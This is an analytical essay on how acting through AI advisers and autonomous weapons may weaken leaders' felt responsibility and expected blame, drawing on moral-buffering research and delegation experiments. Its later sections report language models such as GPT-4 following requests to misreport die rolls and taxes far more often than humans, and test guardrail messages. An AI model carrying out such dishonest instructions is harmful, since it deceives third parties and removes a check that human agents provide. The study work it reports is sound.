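# Diffused responsibility and moral buffering when leaders act through AI systems

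## The argument and its terms

Diffused responsibility is responsibility that several parties share, so that each of them may feel or bear less of it. A moral buffer, a term the engineer Mary Cummings used in writing about computer interfaces, is a layer of machinery or procedure that lets a person keep some distance from the harm they cause. Both ideas apply without computers, but they have entered the debate over military AI because political and military leaders have begun to act through software that sifts intelligence, recommends targets and, in some weapons, attacks them. Critics worry that a leader who acts this way will feel less responsible for the result and expect to lose less if it goes wrong, and will therefore take risks with rival states that the leader would otherwise refuse.

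The worry is about the principal, the person who gives the order or sets the goal, as a possible source of danger. It applies even when the AI delegate (any AI system that carries out, chooses or recommends actions on the principal's behalf) does as the principal instructs.

Suppose a prime minister is in a border dispute with a neighbouring state. Her staff bring her a proposal from a decision-support system, an AI delegate that recommends while a human formally decides. The system has matched a convoy's movements to earlier missile deliveries and ranks a strike on the convoy as urgent. She approves. The strike uses autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Unmanned aircraft cross the border, find vehicles of the approved type and destroy them. Some of the trucks were carrying farm workers. Nineteen civilians die, and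 the neighbour calls up its reserves.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, points out that a system can work exactly as specified and still produce a wrong result. For instance, an algorithm that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile may also flag it in the countryside, where it is ordinary.

### Five senses of responsibility

The prime minister caused the deaths, since the aircraft would have stayed on the ground without her approval. The programmers, the analysts who supplied the data and the officer who sent the proposal up for approval caused them in the same sense. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which builds on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, treats causal responsibility as the most general kind. Because it applies to so many people, it does little to show who is to blame. A person must normally have caused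 a harm to be blamed for it. Liability can extend further, since a person can bear vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution, as *What's my role?* (2024) notes.

She also had a duty to prevent the deaths. This duty was part of her role responsibility, the tasks and duties attached to her office. She had it before the strike, and would have had it even if every truck had been full of missiles. The software's role consisted only of tasks. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, an AI system can't have moral or legal duties because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

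The prime minister is morally to blame if she is the author of the deaths and has no adequate excuse. Her excuse would be that she could not have foreseen what the software got wrong. Some philosophers think that such excuses can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that a commander who chose to switch the weapon on had enough control to deserve blame.

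Accountability for the deaths is different again. It means that others (a court, a parliament, the voters) can demand an explanation from her and impose a sanction. She might lose office without being to blame, or be to blame and still win the next election. Some writers do not distinguish blame from accountability. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on civilian harm in human-AI military teams, reproduces a list that defines moral responsibility by asking who is accountable or answerable, whereas *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* separates being the author of an outcome from being liable to moral sanction for it. The distinction matters for a leader's behaviour because a leader can fear the sanction without accepting authorship of the outcome. Filler also warns against confusing accountability with traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct from logs how a system reached its output.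 A perfect log of the mistake about the convoy would help a court that was already hearing a case against the prime minister, but it would not bring her before one.

Finally, she may or may not feel responsible. Felt responsibility is how far a person regards an outcome as their own doing. Neither of the classifications just described includes it, and it can differ from all the other kinds of responsibility. A leader may feel that the system decided even though she ignored every warning, or never forgive herself despite having taken every reasonable precaution.

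In *AI and the Future of IR* (2024), Toni Erskine, a political theorist at the Australian National University, distinguishes prospective responsibility, the burden of acting rightly in the future, from retrospective responsibility, or blame for what has happened. She argues that people tend to disown both. Remorse after the strike cannot prevent it, and blame can affect the decision only if the principal anticipates it. The blame cost is what a principal expects to lose in office, reputation or liberty if an action goes wrong.

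### Three ways of acting through AI

A leader can act through AI by taking a system's advice, sending autonomous weapons, or authorising an automated defence in advance. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, sorts military AI by whether it is directly involved in lethal force and by how much decision-making authority passes from people to machines. These three ways of acting differ mainly in how much authority the machine has.

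When an AI system only gives advice, the leader formally keeps the decision. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, doubt that this is worth much when the leader can neither understand nor check the output. In the nuclear case, they describe the risk that the human role shrinks to endorsing what the computer has produced. With autonomous weapons, the leader decides that an attack will happen and within what limits, while the weapon selects the specific target, such as a particular truck. With automated defence, the leader sets the conditions under which a system may respond and may be asleep when it does. The last two cases might involve the same model of weapon, but they differ in whether the leader chose the particular attack or only the circumstances in which an attack would follow.

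Automated defence is the oddest of the three, because it can start a war that nobody decided on at the time. Erskine and Miller mention automated responses to cyber attacks and encounters between uncrewed submarines. They cite a scenario by the law professor Ashley Deeks in which such a vessel cannot interpret a warning shot, and the exchange escalates. The leader in that scenario made a decision, but months earlier and in the abstract, and their sense of authorship might have faded considerably by the time of the exchange.

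Militaries were using versions of all three before 2026, at very different levels of command. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) reports that many drones and other weapons already had fully automated engagement modes. Erskine cites Phalanx, a US Navy defence system that can search for, track and engage a target on its own, and a UN report's claim that Kargu-2 drones attacked Libyan forces in fully autonomous mode in 2020. She also describes how the American and Israeli militaries have used algorithms that recommend targets.

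AI systems that advise a head of government on whether to go to war were still speculative in January 2026, according to Erskine and Miller, though they thought such systems were imminent and AI already fed into these decisions indirectly through intelligence analysis. Their judgement may soon be out of date. Late in 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements that opened their models to American defence or national security work, and some of the agreements explicitly promised support for planning and decision making. On nuclear weapons, however, Erskine and Miller find broad agreement among governments that a human must decide. The prime minister's position is therefore partly a projection. The aircraft and the targeting software have counterparts in service, but Erskine and Miller could point to none for the machine that advises her on whether to go to war.

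### The premises

The argument about leaders has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Acting through AI lowers the responsibility a leader feels for the result.
2. Acting through AI lowers the blame a leader can expect if the result is bad.
3. Felt responsibility and expected blame restrain leaders from risky confrontations with rivals.
4. So leaders who act through AI accept riskier confrontations.

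The risk may be of initiation, which means starting a confrontation, or of escalation, which means making an existing one more violent. The prime minister's strike could be either, depending on what the neighbour had already done.

A leader's personal deterrent can be roughly expressed as *p* × (*F* + *B*), where *p* is her estimate of the chance that a confrontation goes badly, *F* is the weight she gives to having been responsible for a disaster, and *B* is her blame cost. This is in addition to whatever her country stands to lose. The first two premises amount to the claim that AI shrinks *F* and *B*. Suppose that *F* is 4 and *B* is 6. If acting through AI halves *F* and leaves *B* alone, the deterrent falls from 10*p* to 8*p*. If it halves *F* but raises *B* to 8, because voters find killing by machine especially repellent, the deterrent stays at 10*p* and the conclusion fails although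 the first premise is true. The numbers are arbitrary, and there is no common scale for guilt and lost elections, but the structure of the argument does not depend on them. The argument can survive if one of the first two premises is false, provided that AI does not increase the quantity it was supposed to shrink.

The case for the first premise rests, so far, on reasoning about how people see machines. Erskine argues that because AI systems are opaque and people tend to treat them as independent agents, leaders may think the duty of restraint has passed to the machine, or that they share it with the machine, and so feel less answerable. Filler describes leaders who come to experience violence as "technically authorized rather than personally owned". Both writers describe what may happen in a leader's mind, but neither measures it. Erskine relies on research into automation bias, the tendency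 to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary information. That research is about whether people check the machine, and a person can defer to a machine and still feel responsible for the outcome.

Filler reports that persistent high-definition surveillance often exposes drone operators to moral injury and to watching the consequences of killing at length, the opposite of the detachment critics expected. Physical distance therefore need not produce emotional distance. The finding does not transfer directly to a prime minister, who does not watch the video for hours.

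Using AI could increase the blame a leader faces as well as reduce it. Deeks, in a brief within Erskine's report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), suggests that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error, in which case the neighbour would be angrier over the nineteen dead because software chose the convoy. Detailed logs could also make the prime minister's part easier to prove, a point Filler makes about commanders generally. The philosophical dispute over responsibility gaps has limited bearing on this premise, which concerns the blame she can expect rather than the blame she deserves. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, and a calculating leader has reason to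 think mostly about public accountability.

The premise about restraint might also fail if leaders hold back mainly because they fear losing the war, since halving their guilt and blame would then change little. Leaders can be blamed for restraint too. If the prime minister had refused the strike and missiles from that convoy had landed on a town, the recommendation on file would have been evidence against her. Expecting less blame would make it easier for a leader in that position to hold back.

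Riskier conduct by leaders who use AI would not prove the argument right either, because AI can also change *p*. Erskine's 2025 report distinguishes two dangers. Misplaced responsibility, which is close to the first premise, is the illusion, created by reliance on AI, that the tool can replace the leader as a responsible agent. Predicted permissibility is the danger that forecasts put unwarranted certainty into judgements about war, so that a leader might strike out of false confidence while feeling just as responsible as before. According to the report, each would make starting a war appear more permissible in particular cases, which is a weaker claim than that leaders will start more wars. In a brief in the same report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue, by contrast, that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis see that a rival is acting out of fear, and so reduce the pressure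 to escalate.

### What AI has to add

Leaders already act at a distance. A prime minister fifty years ago would have relied on human analysts and sent human pilots, and she too would have read about the farm workers in a report. Filler treats AI as a further step in a progression that includes long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles, and notes that the telegraph, radio and the intercontinental missile had already pushed commanders towards delegating authority in advance. In his view, delegation has never relieved leaders of responsibility. He gives the example of a US Navy captain who loses her command because her ship collides with another through negligence while she is asleep in her cabin.

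The navy can enforce that rule about accountability, but feelings of responsibility are harder to regulate, and people shed responsibility long before they had software to help. Erskine quotes Michael Barnett, who wrote about the United Nations and the Rwandan genocide, on how guilty parties in international politics say so many other people and institutions share in a wrong that their own culpability shrinks to "a meaningless fraction".

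The argument holds only if AI puts leaders at a greater distance from what is done than human subordinates do. The useful comparison is between a prime minister who acts through analysts and pilots and one who acts through software and autonomous aircraft, with the same information and target. Comparing the second prime minister with a leader who pulls the trigger in person would attribute to AI an effect that any delegate might have had.

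Human and AI delegates differ in several ways that could matter, and not all of the differences favour the argument. Human subordinates can be blamed. If pilots had misidentified the trucks, a court martial could try them and the prime minister could point to the verdict. Nobody can court-martial an aircraft, so the public may look for someone higher up to blame. Delegating to a machine may also change how responsible the leader feels. Erskine worries that a leader will think the machine shares her duty to do right when it can bear no part of that duty, leaving no one with the share she believes she has handed over. Filler adds that a confident prediction of attack may make a strike seem compelled rather than chosen, although a forceful intelligence chief can have the same effect. A human pilot, unlike the aircraft in the example, can also refuse an order on grounds of conscience, and the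 person who gave the order then has to consider the question again.

The number of people involved may also matter. If AI joins an existing staff, the decision has one more apparent party, and the leader's share of responsibility may seem smaller. If AI replaces the staff, the leader has fewer people to share responsibility with, and a prime minister alone with a recommendation and an approval button could feel more exposed than one surrounded by generals. An experiment that tests the argument therefore has to include people who delegate to another person as well as people who delegate to a machine.

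## Moral buffering

The idea that people feel less responsible when they act through a machine owes much to research on computer screens. Mary Cummings, a US Navy fighter pilot who became an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote for people who design military software. Her early article *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) dealt with weapons that need a person only when their goal changes, and with swarms, which take the person even further from each decision. Her *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) extended the argument to any interface through which people can cause harm, including hospital software.

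Cummings begins with two accidents. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The ship's display did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, so the controllers had to work it out during combat, and they believed the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. In the Iraq war the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Cummings thinks these accidents raise questions about responsibility as well as usability, but they are weak evidence of detachment. The Vincennes controllers made a mistake about the facts, and nothing in her account shows that they cared less about whom they might kill.

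### Distance and obedience

Cummings starts her argument about responsibility with physical distance. She draws on Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, who holds that soldiers resist killing less the further they are from the enemy. Resistance is high in hand-to-hand fighting, falls through knife, bayonet, pistol and rifle range, and is lowest among bomber and artillery crews. Grossman reports virtually no refusals to fire from long range and a significant number at close quarters. These cases differ in more than distance, since an artillery crew works as a team under supervision and a soldier fighting hand to hand may be alone.

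Emotional distance can grow even when physical distance stays the same. Soldiers may come to see the enemy as less than human, and a video screen or thermal sight can also make killing easier, which Grossman calls "Nintendo warfare". Cummings gives the example of a military planning tool that used a cheerful dog to represent its help function. She thinks such features could make planning an attack feel like play. She does not show that the dog changed anyone's decision, and she acknowledges that some people might defend it as a way to relieve a planner's stress.

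Cummings also considered cruise missiles and unmanned combat aircraft that operators can retarget in flight. American forces had recently used missiles in Iraq that could hit a target from more than 1,000 miles away. Older weapons required months of planning and could not be redirected after launch, but a commander might retarget the newer ones in minutes. She feared that commanders would skip the deliberation that planning had forced on them. This worry is partly separate from moral buffering, because a commander who feels the full weight of a decision can still make it badly in a hurry.

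Cummings used the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s to illustrate how distance affects ordinary people. A researcher told each subject to give another person, the "learner", stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the learner was working with Milgram. By Cummings's account, 70 per cent of subjects refused when they could see the learner, compared with 35 per cent when he was remote and out of contact. The 70 per cent figure comes from a variant in which the subject had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate. When the two merely sat in the same room, 60 per cent refused to continue to the strongest shock.

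Milgram suggested several reasons for the difference. Subjects who cannot see the learner know in the abstract that he may be suffering, but few signs of it reach them, and they find it easier to put him out of mind. Milgram wrote that a bombardier likewise knows that his bombs kill, but that this knowledge is "divested of affect".

Unlike Milgram's subjects, who were obeying an authority, a political leader is the authority. Another of Milgram's variants comes closer to the leader's position. The subject did only a supporting task while a second person worked the switch, and 37 of 40 subjects continued to the end. They were still under orders, but like a leader they left the harmful act to someone else. Because the intermediary was human, the result suggests that any kind of intermediary can make it easier to cause harm, but it gives no reason to think that a machine does so more than a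 pilot would.

### The machine as authority and agent

Cummings suggests that people may come to treat an interface as a legitimate authority, so that even a commander seems to be obeying it. Her example is APACHE, a scoring system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended doctors only to consult it. She argues that because its recommendations had been consistently accurate, overworked staff might come to treat them as the default, and a doctor could then think that the computer had decided to turn off a patient's life support. Cummings presents this as a risk and does not quote any doctor who thought so.

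Some systems also seem to have a will of their own. Airline pilots ask about their automated flight controls, "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" This impression tends to arise when a system acts without human intervention and gives its operator little feedback. Cummings links it to responsibility by citing interviews with 29 male computer science undergraduates, who tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. But people can partly blame a computer without blaming themselves any less, because responsibility is not necessarily a fixed amount to be divided.

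People also take less responsibility for a task when they work on it collectively, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Cummings thinks a computer probably counts as one more member of the group. She suggests designing systems that need as few people as possible, but says the effect of computers on a group's sense of moral responsibility needs far more research.

### Moral disengagement

Cummings relates the buffer to the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. Bandura argued that people usually refrain from cruelty because they expect to condemn themselves for it, but that they can escape this self-condemnation by reinterpreting what they are doing. He described eight ways of doing so, and several apply to a leader who acts through software.

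The most obvious of Bandura's mechanisms is displacement of responsibility, in which people attribute their actions to someone else's authority. The prime minister who approved the strike on the convoy might tell herself that the system had ranked it as urgent. Bandura was writing mainly about people who act under orders. A head of government has no superior to point to, so a machine that seems authoritative may be more useful to her than to a lieutenant. Diffusion of responsibility would apply if she saw the strike as the joint work of analysts, officers and software. Another mechanism is euphemistic labelling, the use of softer words for harmful acts. Cummings's example is "distant punishment", a military term for killing the enemy from afar. People can also ignore or play down the consequences of their actions, which is easier when those consequences are out of sight. Some of the other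 mechanisms, such as blaming the victims, do not require a machine.

Moral disengagement is something a person does, and the buffer is a part of their surroundings that makes it easier. Two leaders with the same software could therefore behave quite differently if only one of them uses it as an excuse.

### Trusting the machine and hiding behind it

Cummings also discusses automation bias in the same paper, and it is easy to confuse with moral buffering. She cites an experiment in which 39 of 40 subjects made errors by following wrong automated directions, although they had contrary evidence and could have checked. In another, subjects who had to justify their performance in a flight simulation made fewer such errors. She does not report how responsible the subjects felt in either experiment.

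A leader can distrust a machine's judgement and still feel less responsible when acting on its recommendation. Suppose a prime minister has seen an AI system misread convoys and puts little faith in its ranking. She wants a strike as a show of resolve, and the system recommends one. She shows no automation bias, because she isn't relying on the system's judgement, but the recommendation may still make her feel less guilty.

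In the formula for a leader's personal deterrent, automation bias mostly distorts *p*, her estimate of the risk, whereas the moral buffer lowers *F*, the weight she gives to her own responsibility. Better software would reduce the harm from automation bias, since people would follow fewer wrong recommendations, but it might strengthen the buffer. In Cummings's hospital example, the staff are tempted to let the system decide because its record is good.

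### From the operator to the war room

Cummings was writing mainly about people at consoles. Erskine extends the argument to governments, starting with the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic sentry gun. It can find, track and shoot a target by itself, but the current version fires only after an operator enters a password and then gives a manual command. If operators uncritically accept the gun's targets, Erskine argues, they have in effect left the loop, because they no longer accept the decisions as their own. She fears the same could happen in a government that uses software to estimate threats, forecast casualties and predict the cost of a war. In her view, cabinets and international organisations are as vulnerable as individuals, and she cites studies in which automation bias persisted in teams such as aircrews.

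Those studies don't show whether a cabinet that failed to check the machine would also feel less responsible for the war. Evidence on that has to come from experiments that measure how responsible people feel after they delegate to a machine.

Erskine and Miller extend the argument to chatbots. They point out that large language models, which produce text by predicting the next symbol, can pass for human in conversation, and that users tend to credit them with judgement and self-reflection. A political or military leader might then imagine that such a system can bear responsibility, and so feel "off the moral hook". Erskine and Miller call these attributions mistaken and "perhaps wishful". If they are wishful, even an unconvincing system could persuade a leader who wants to believe that the machine made the decision.

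Erskine and Miller offer no new evidence that leaders feel a moral buffer. They cite Cummings's 2006 paper and two articles by Erskine, whose account of the buffer relies on Cummings. The argument therefore rests largely on evidence from Grossman's soldiers, Milgram's subjects and 29 students, none of whom was a national leader.

The structure of government may also weaken moral buffering. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect different ones to develop their own AI systems, so a president in a crisis could face conflicting recommendations. A leader who has to choose between them cannot easily believe that an AI system made the decision. She could, however, choose the recommendation she already preferred and feel reassured by it.

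Erskine thinks that a leader who feels relieved of responsibility by an AI system is wrong. When a tool helps people foresee consequences and deliberate, others may expect more of them, so a prime minister whose software forecasts casualties has a heavier duty of restraint than one without it. This argument is about how responsible she is, and she may accept it in principle but still not feel that responsibility when a proposal arrives.

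### What the leader sees

Grossman finds hardly any refusals to kill at the far end of his distance scale, and a prime minister in her office is farther away still. More distance or a different kind of aircraft can therefore hardly lower her resistance much. For her, the buffer would have to work through the machine's apparent authority and agency, the parts of Cummings's argument with the least evidence.

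Technology can also bring leaders closer to the people their decisions affect. In comments for a symposium on drone warfare, Cummings warned that drones and their networks had cut the time it takes to find a suspected enemy and authorise an attack from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Because people kill more readily at a distance, she thought this loss of time to reflect could lead to more killing. But she also thought the same networks might make decisions more ethical, because lawyers, politicians and military leaders could all watch one video feed and agree on the right course. The prime minister in the border dispute had no such feed, only a proposal and a ranking. AI may buffer a leader when a score replaces pictures of people on a road, but much less when she gets both.

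Filler reports moral injury among drone crews, which fits poorly with the idea of a moral buffer. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, defines moral injury in the standard way, as damage to a person's conscience after they commit, witness or fail to prevent acts that violate their moral beliefs. A drone crew may follow a man for weeks and know his habits and his family by the time it kills him.

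Milgram's explanation can accommodate drone crews' distress, because it depended on whether people perceive their victim's suffering, and a drone crew perceives a great deal from a long way off. However, the distress does not show that the crews felt responsible when they fired. By Alexander's definition, a witness can suffer moral injury without regarding the act as their own. The injury also comes afterwards, so someone who fired readily may suffer for years. Crews often face this danger, but that does not establish how many of them suffer, or whether they fare worse than pilots who fly over the target.

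Autonomous weapons could spare soldiers from watching much of what the weapons do. Alexander, a US Navy officer, quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if such weapons bore the burden of killing. Alexander thinks it is too quick to assume that the operator will feel no connection with what the weapon does. He draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour's view that a person and the tool they are using act as a single unit, and on research into soldiers who treat their robots as if they were alive. He also compares the operator to an infantry company commander, who cannot control what each Marine does once he has sent them out but still feels the burden if one of them breaks the laws of war.

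The comparison suggests that delegating to something autonomous need not make people feel less responsible. Alexander's argument is theoretical, though, and he confines it to the tactical level. An infantry commander has trained with his Marines and knows their names, but a prime minister has no such bond with an aircraft and may know nothing about how it selects a truck as a target.

### Whether judgement wears away

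In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026), a lecturer in military ethics at the University of New South Wales, argues that decisions about war require a "tragic sensibility", an awareness that foresight has limits, that uncertainty is permanent and that unchecked ambition is dangerous. He expects reliance on AI to erode this awareness. This danger would remain even if leaders felt fully responsible.

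Renic considers two tests from the just war tradition, the body of thought about when and how states may rightly fight. The first is whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success, and the second is whether a limited strike is likely to escalate. Both look well suited to software that calculates probabilities, and Renic concedes that people have applied them badly. Leaders have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory and gone to war out of fear, revenge and frustration. In 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

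He objects that success in war is partly a moral and political question. He argues that before the 2011 intervention in Libya, a good enough system would have correctly predicted a swift military victory for NATO, but would not have prompted anyone to ask what would become of the country afterwards. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics and enemy body counts while they neglected Vietnamese history and culture. This supports his claim that relying on numbers can lead people to neglect judgement, but it happened without AI, so it does not show that AI makes the problem worse than human statisticians would.

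Renic's other concern is action bias, an irrational preference for acting over doing nothing, as when a goalkeeper facing a penalty dives although he could stay where he is. He thinks working with AI systems may train people into patterns of action. He cites press reports that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. As he says, the parallel with a decision about war is imperfect. Lavender's users worked through many targets in a war already under way, whereas a head of government faces few such choices and usually has advisers who disagree.

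Karina Vold, a researcher at Cambridge and Toronto who wrote for the same collection, looks for the benefits of AI support while acknowledging its risks. According to Erskine and Miller's summary, she argues that software could help commanders by narrowing and ranking their options, helping them picture a situation, and offsetting emotional and physical fatigue. Her article *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming* makes a similar case for decisions by states, where AI might improve leaders' memory, planning and understanding of other minds.

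Most of this is compatible with what Renic says. A rested leader who better understands her rival's fears would probably make fewer of the mistakes he lists. Vold and Renic disagree about narrowing the options. Vold counts a shorter list as a gain, because a commander under pressure cannot weigh everything. Renic thinks much depends on which options were removed, since one of them may be to wait or to negotiate. He wants governments to deliberately keep enough time in the process for political, legal and moral argument. Vold draws on existing work in psychology, philosophy and military organisations, and Renic draws on history and ethics. Neither compares leaders who used such systems with leaders who did not.

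Renic has the stronger case where a system supplies only a recommendation, as in the border dispute. The prime minister could approve the strike without asking what it was for. Vold's kind of support might have given her several courses of action, an estimate of how the neighbour would read each one, and the chance that the trucks carried civilians. If she had then gone ahead, she would have found it harder to tell herself that she could not have known the risks.

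## Experiments on delegating to machines

Economists and psychologists have used games played for small sums of money to test how people behave when they act through an intermediary. The older experiments used human intermediaries. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments using a form of the dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say. The players dividing the money repeatedly either chose how much to share or hired an agent to choose for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents chose, and in many cases close to nothing.

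The principal in such a game does not have to ask the agent to be stingy. An agent who wants more work has a reason to keep the recipient's share low, and the principal only has to keep hiring that agent. Economists usually explain delegation by efficiency, since an agent may be better at the job. Hamman and colleagues add that people may delegate to avoid direct responsibility for selfish or unethical behaviour.

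Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let principals decide whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave recipients less than the agents did. Perhaps people who are comfortable being selfish see no point in using an agent. Their *F* in the formula for a leader's personal deterrent would already be close to zero, so a machine could hardly lower it, and a moral buffer would matter most to leaders with scruples.

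### Ways of asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when they delegate to machines. More than 8,000 people took part, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. The researchers started from the idea that people often pass up a chance to cheat because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. They expected this reluctance to weaken when people could get a machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to.

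Most of the experiments used a die-roll task. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent for every point reported. The true total was 35 and the highest possible total was 60, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying. The sum is tiny, but other studies have linked cheating in this task to dodging fares on public transport and to deceptive selling.

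In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to hand the reporting to a simple algorithm. Those who delegated instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote explicit rules, stating which number the machine should report for each face of the die. Others trained it by choosing a set of earlier reports that were honest, sometimes too high, or always six. The rest set its goal on a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A later study let people write instructions in ordinary language.

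| How participants acted | What they had to specify | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | Each number | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | The number to report for each face | About 75% |
| Training data | A set of examples to imitate | About 50% |
| High-level goal | A point between accuracy and profit | About 15% |
| Ordinary language (later study) | Written instructions | About 75% |

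The results fit the main prediction made by Köbis and colleagues. A participant who turns the dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when the die shows a one", and can tell herself that the machine chose the method. They call this plausible deniability.

The researchers had not predicted the drop in honesty from 95 to 75 per cent under explicit rules. The rules left nothing vague, and they expected writing them to feel much like lying in person. One possible reason for the drop is that a rule is a general policy, written without a particular roll in mind. A leader who sets the conditions for an automated defence months before an attack would also be deciding without a particular case in mind. But nobody in the experiment wrote rules for a human clerk, so it can't show whether people became less honest because they were using a machine or because they were deciding in advance.

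The 15 per cent figure needs care because only one of the seven positions on the dial counted as honest, so a participant choosing at random would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the participants were evidently not choosing at random. The Max Planck Institute reports that between a third and a half cheated to the fullest extent, and random choice would have put only a seventh of them at that end. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the exact share of honest people under each.

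A second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional. About half delegated whether or not the instructions could be vague, although the researchers had expected vagueness to make delegation more common. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as the people in the first study. So people took advantage of vague instructions once they were using a machine, but the chance to be vague did not lead more of them to use one. A government might likewise adopt a system for its speed, and its leader might discover only later that it also provides an excuse.

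### The same request to a person and a machine

The first two studies compared using a machine with acting in person. Köbis and colleagues also compared delegating to a machine with delegating to a person. They asked 390 principals to do the die-roll task themselves, write instructions for a human agent and write instructions for a chatbot, in random order. Afterwards, the principals stated what they had meant each agent to report. Principals asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not ask for significantly more from the chatbot than from the human.

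Independent raters who did not know whether an instruction was for a person or a machine judged more of the instructions to be dishonest, about 40 per cent. They too found no difference between the two kinds.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income, on which they paid a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Cheating cost a charity that most of them supported. The 695 principals in the analysis intended a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent of their income on average, and a machine to declare 82.9 per cent. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither human raters nor a language model could detect it in the wording of the instructions.

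In a supplementary experiment, principals chose an agent based on its past reports instead of writing instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. As in the hiring game of Hamman and colleagues, a principal could get the result she wanted without asking anyone to do wrong.

For the argument about leaders, the tax result and the supplementary experiment are the best evidence here that people behave worse through a machine than through a person. The tax result shows a difference of two percentage points, and the die-roll task showed no clear difference. The much larger differences came from how the principal could give the instruction. Köbis and colleagues point out that there are more ways to instruct a machine than a person, and that some of them make it easier to ask for cheating.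 But a principal can also give a human agent a vague goal. A prime minister has always been able to tell a general to "deal with" the missile deliveries without asking how it would be done. The researchers did not test whether people abuse a vague goal more when they give it to a machine than to a person.

### Losing a subordinate's refusal

Human and machine agents differed far more in how they responded to instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as human agents in the die-roll task and gave the same instructions to GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal intended, so an agent who refused to cheat lost money.

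Human and machine agents nearly always complied when principals asked for honest reports. When principals asked for complete dishonesty, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 93 per cent. In the tax game, the figures were 26 per cent for human agents and 61 per cent for machines. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so it did not come from people writing more carefully to humans.

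The tax game also shows that resistance can take a milder form than refusal. Among human agents whose principal wanted to declare nothing, 35 per cent declared everything, 39 per cent declared part of the income and 26 per cent did as the principal wished. Machines also declared everything in 35 per cent of cases, but chose a middle figure in only 4 per cent. The gap therefore came from people who cheated less than the principal wanted. Some of them may have had scruples, while others may have chosen a middle figure because they were unsure what the principal intended. An officer can similarly carry out an order in the most limited way that still counts as obedience.

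This finding about compliance is separate from the one about vague instructions. Vague instructions let a principal ask for something wrong without admitting it to herself. A principal who openly tells a chatbot to cheat doesn't get that benefit, but she is still more likely to get her way than if she had asked a person.

Removing the people who could refuse a leader's orders is dangerous even if the moral buffer does not exist. Suppose the prime minister feels exactly as responsible for the strike on the convoy as she would if she had sent pilots. With an aircraft that flies itself, nobody carrying out her order can object, and no pilot's refusal can make her reconsider. She may also give orders that she would have held back if she expected her officers to balk. The experiments did not test this last possibility, because principals wrote their instructions once and received no objections.

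The human agents were also freer to refuse than soldiers are. They were strangers online who would lose only a bonus of a few cents by refusing, while a pilot who refuses an order risks a trial and a career. In Milgram's experiments, nearly everyone carried on when an authority gave them only a supporting task. Military subordinates may therefore refuse less often than the people in the die-roll task. If so, replacing them with machines would remove a weaker check than these figures suggest. But pilots may object more strongly to killing farm workers than a stranger objects to misreporting a die roll.

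### What guardrails changed

Köbis and colleagues then tested whether guardrails, short messages meant to discourage dishonesty, could make models refuse requests to cheat. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and newer GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Without any message, Llama complied with 79 per cent of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the other three with 98 per cent.

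The researchers wrote three messages. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. The second described inaccurate reporting of the die roll as dishonest. The third prohibited misreporting the rolls under any circumstances. They placed each message either at the end of the principal's request or in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a developer or company gives a model.

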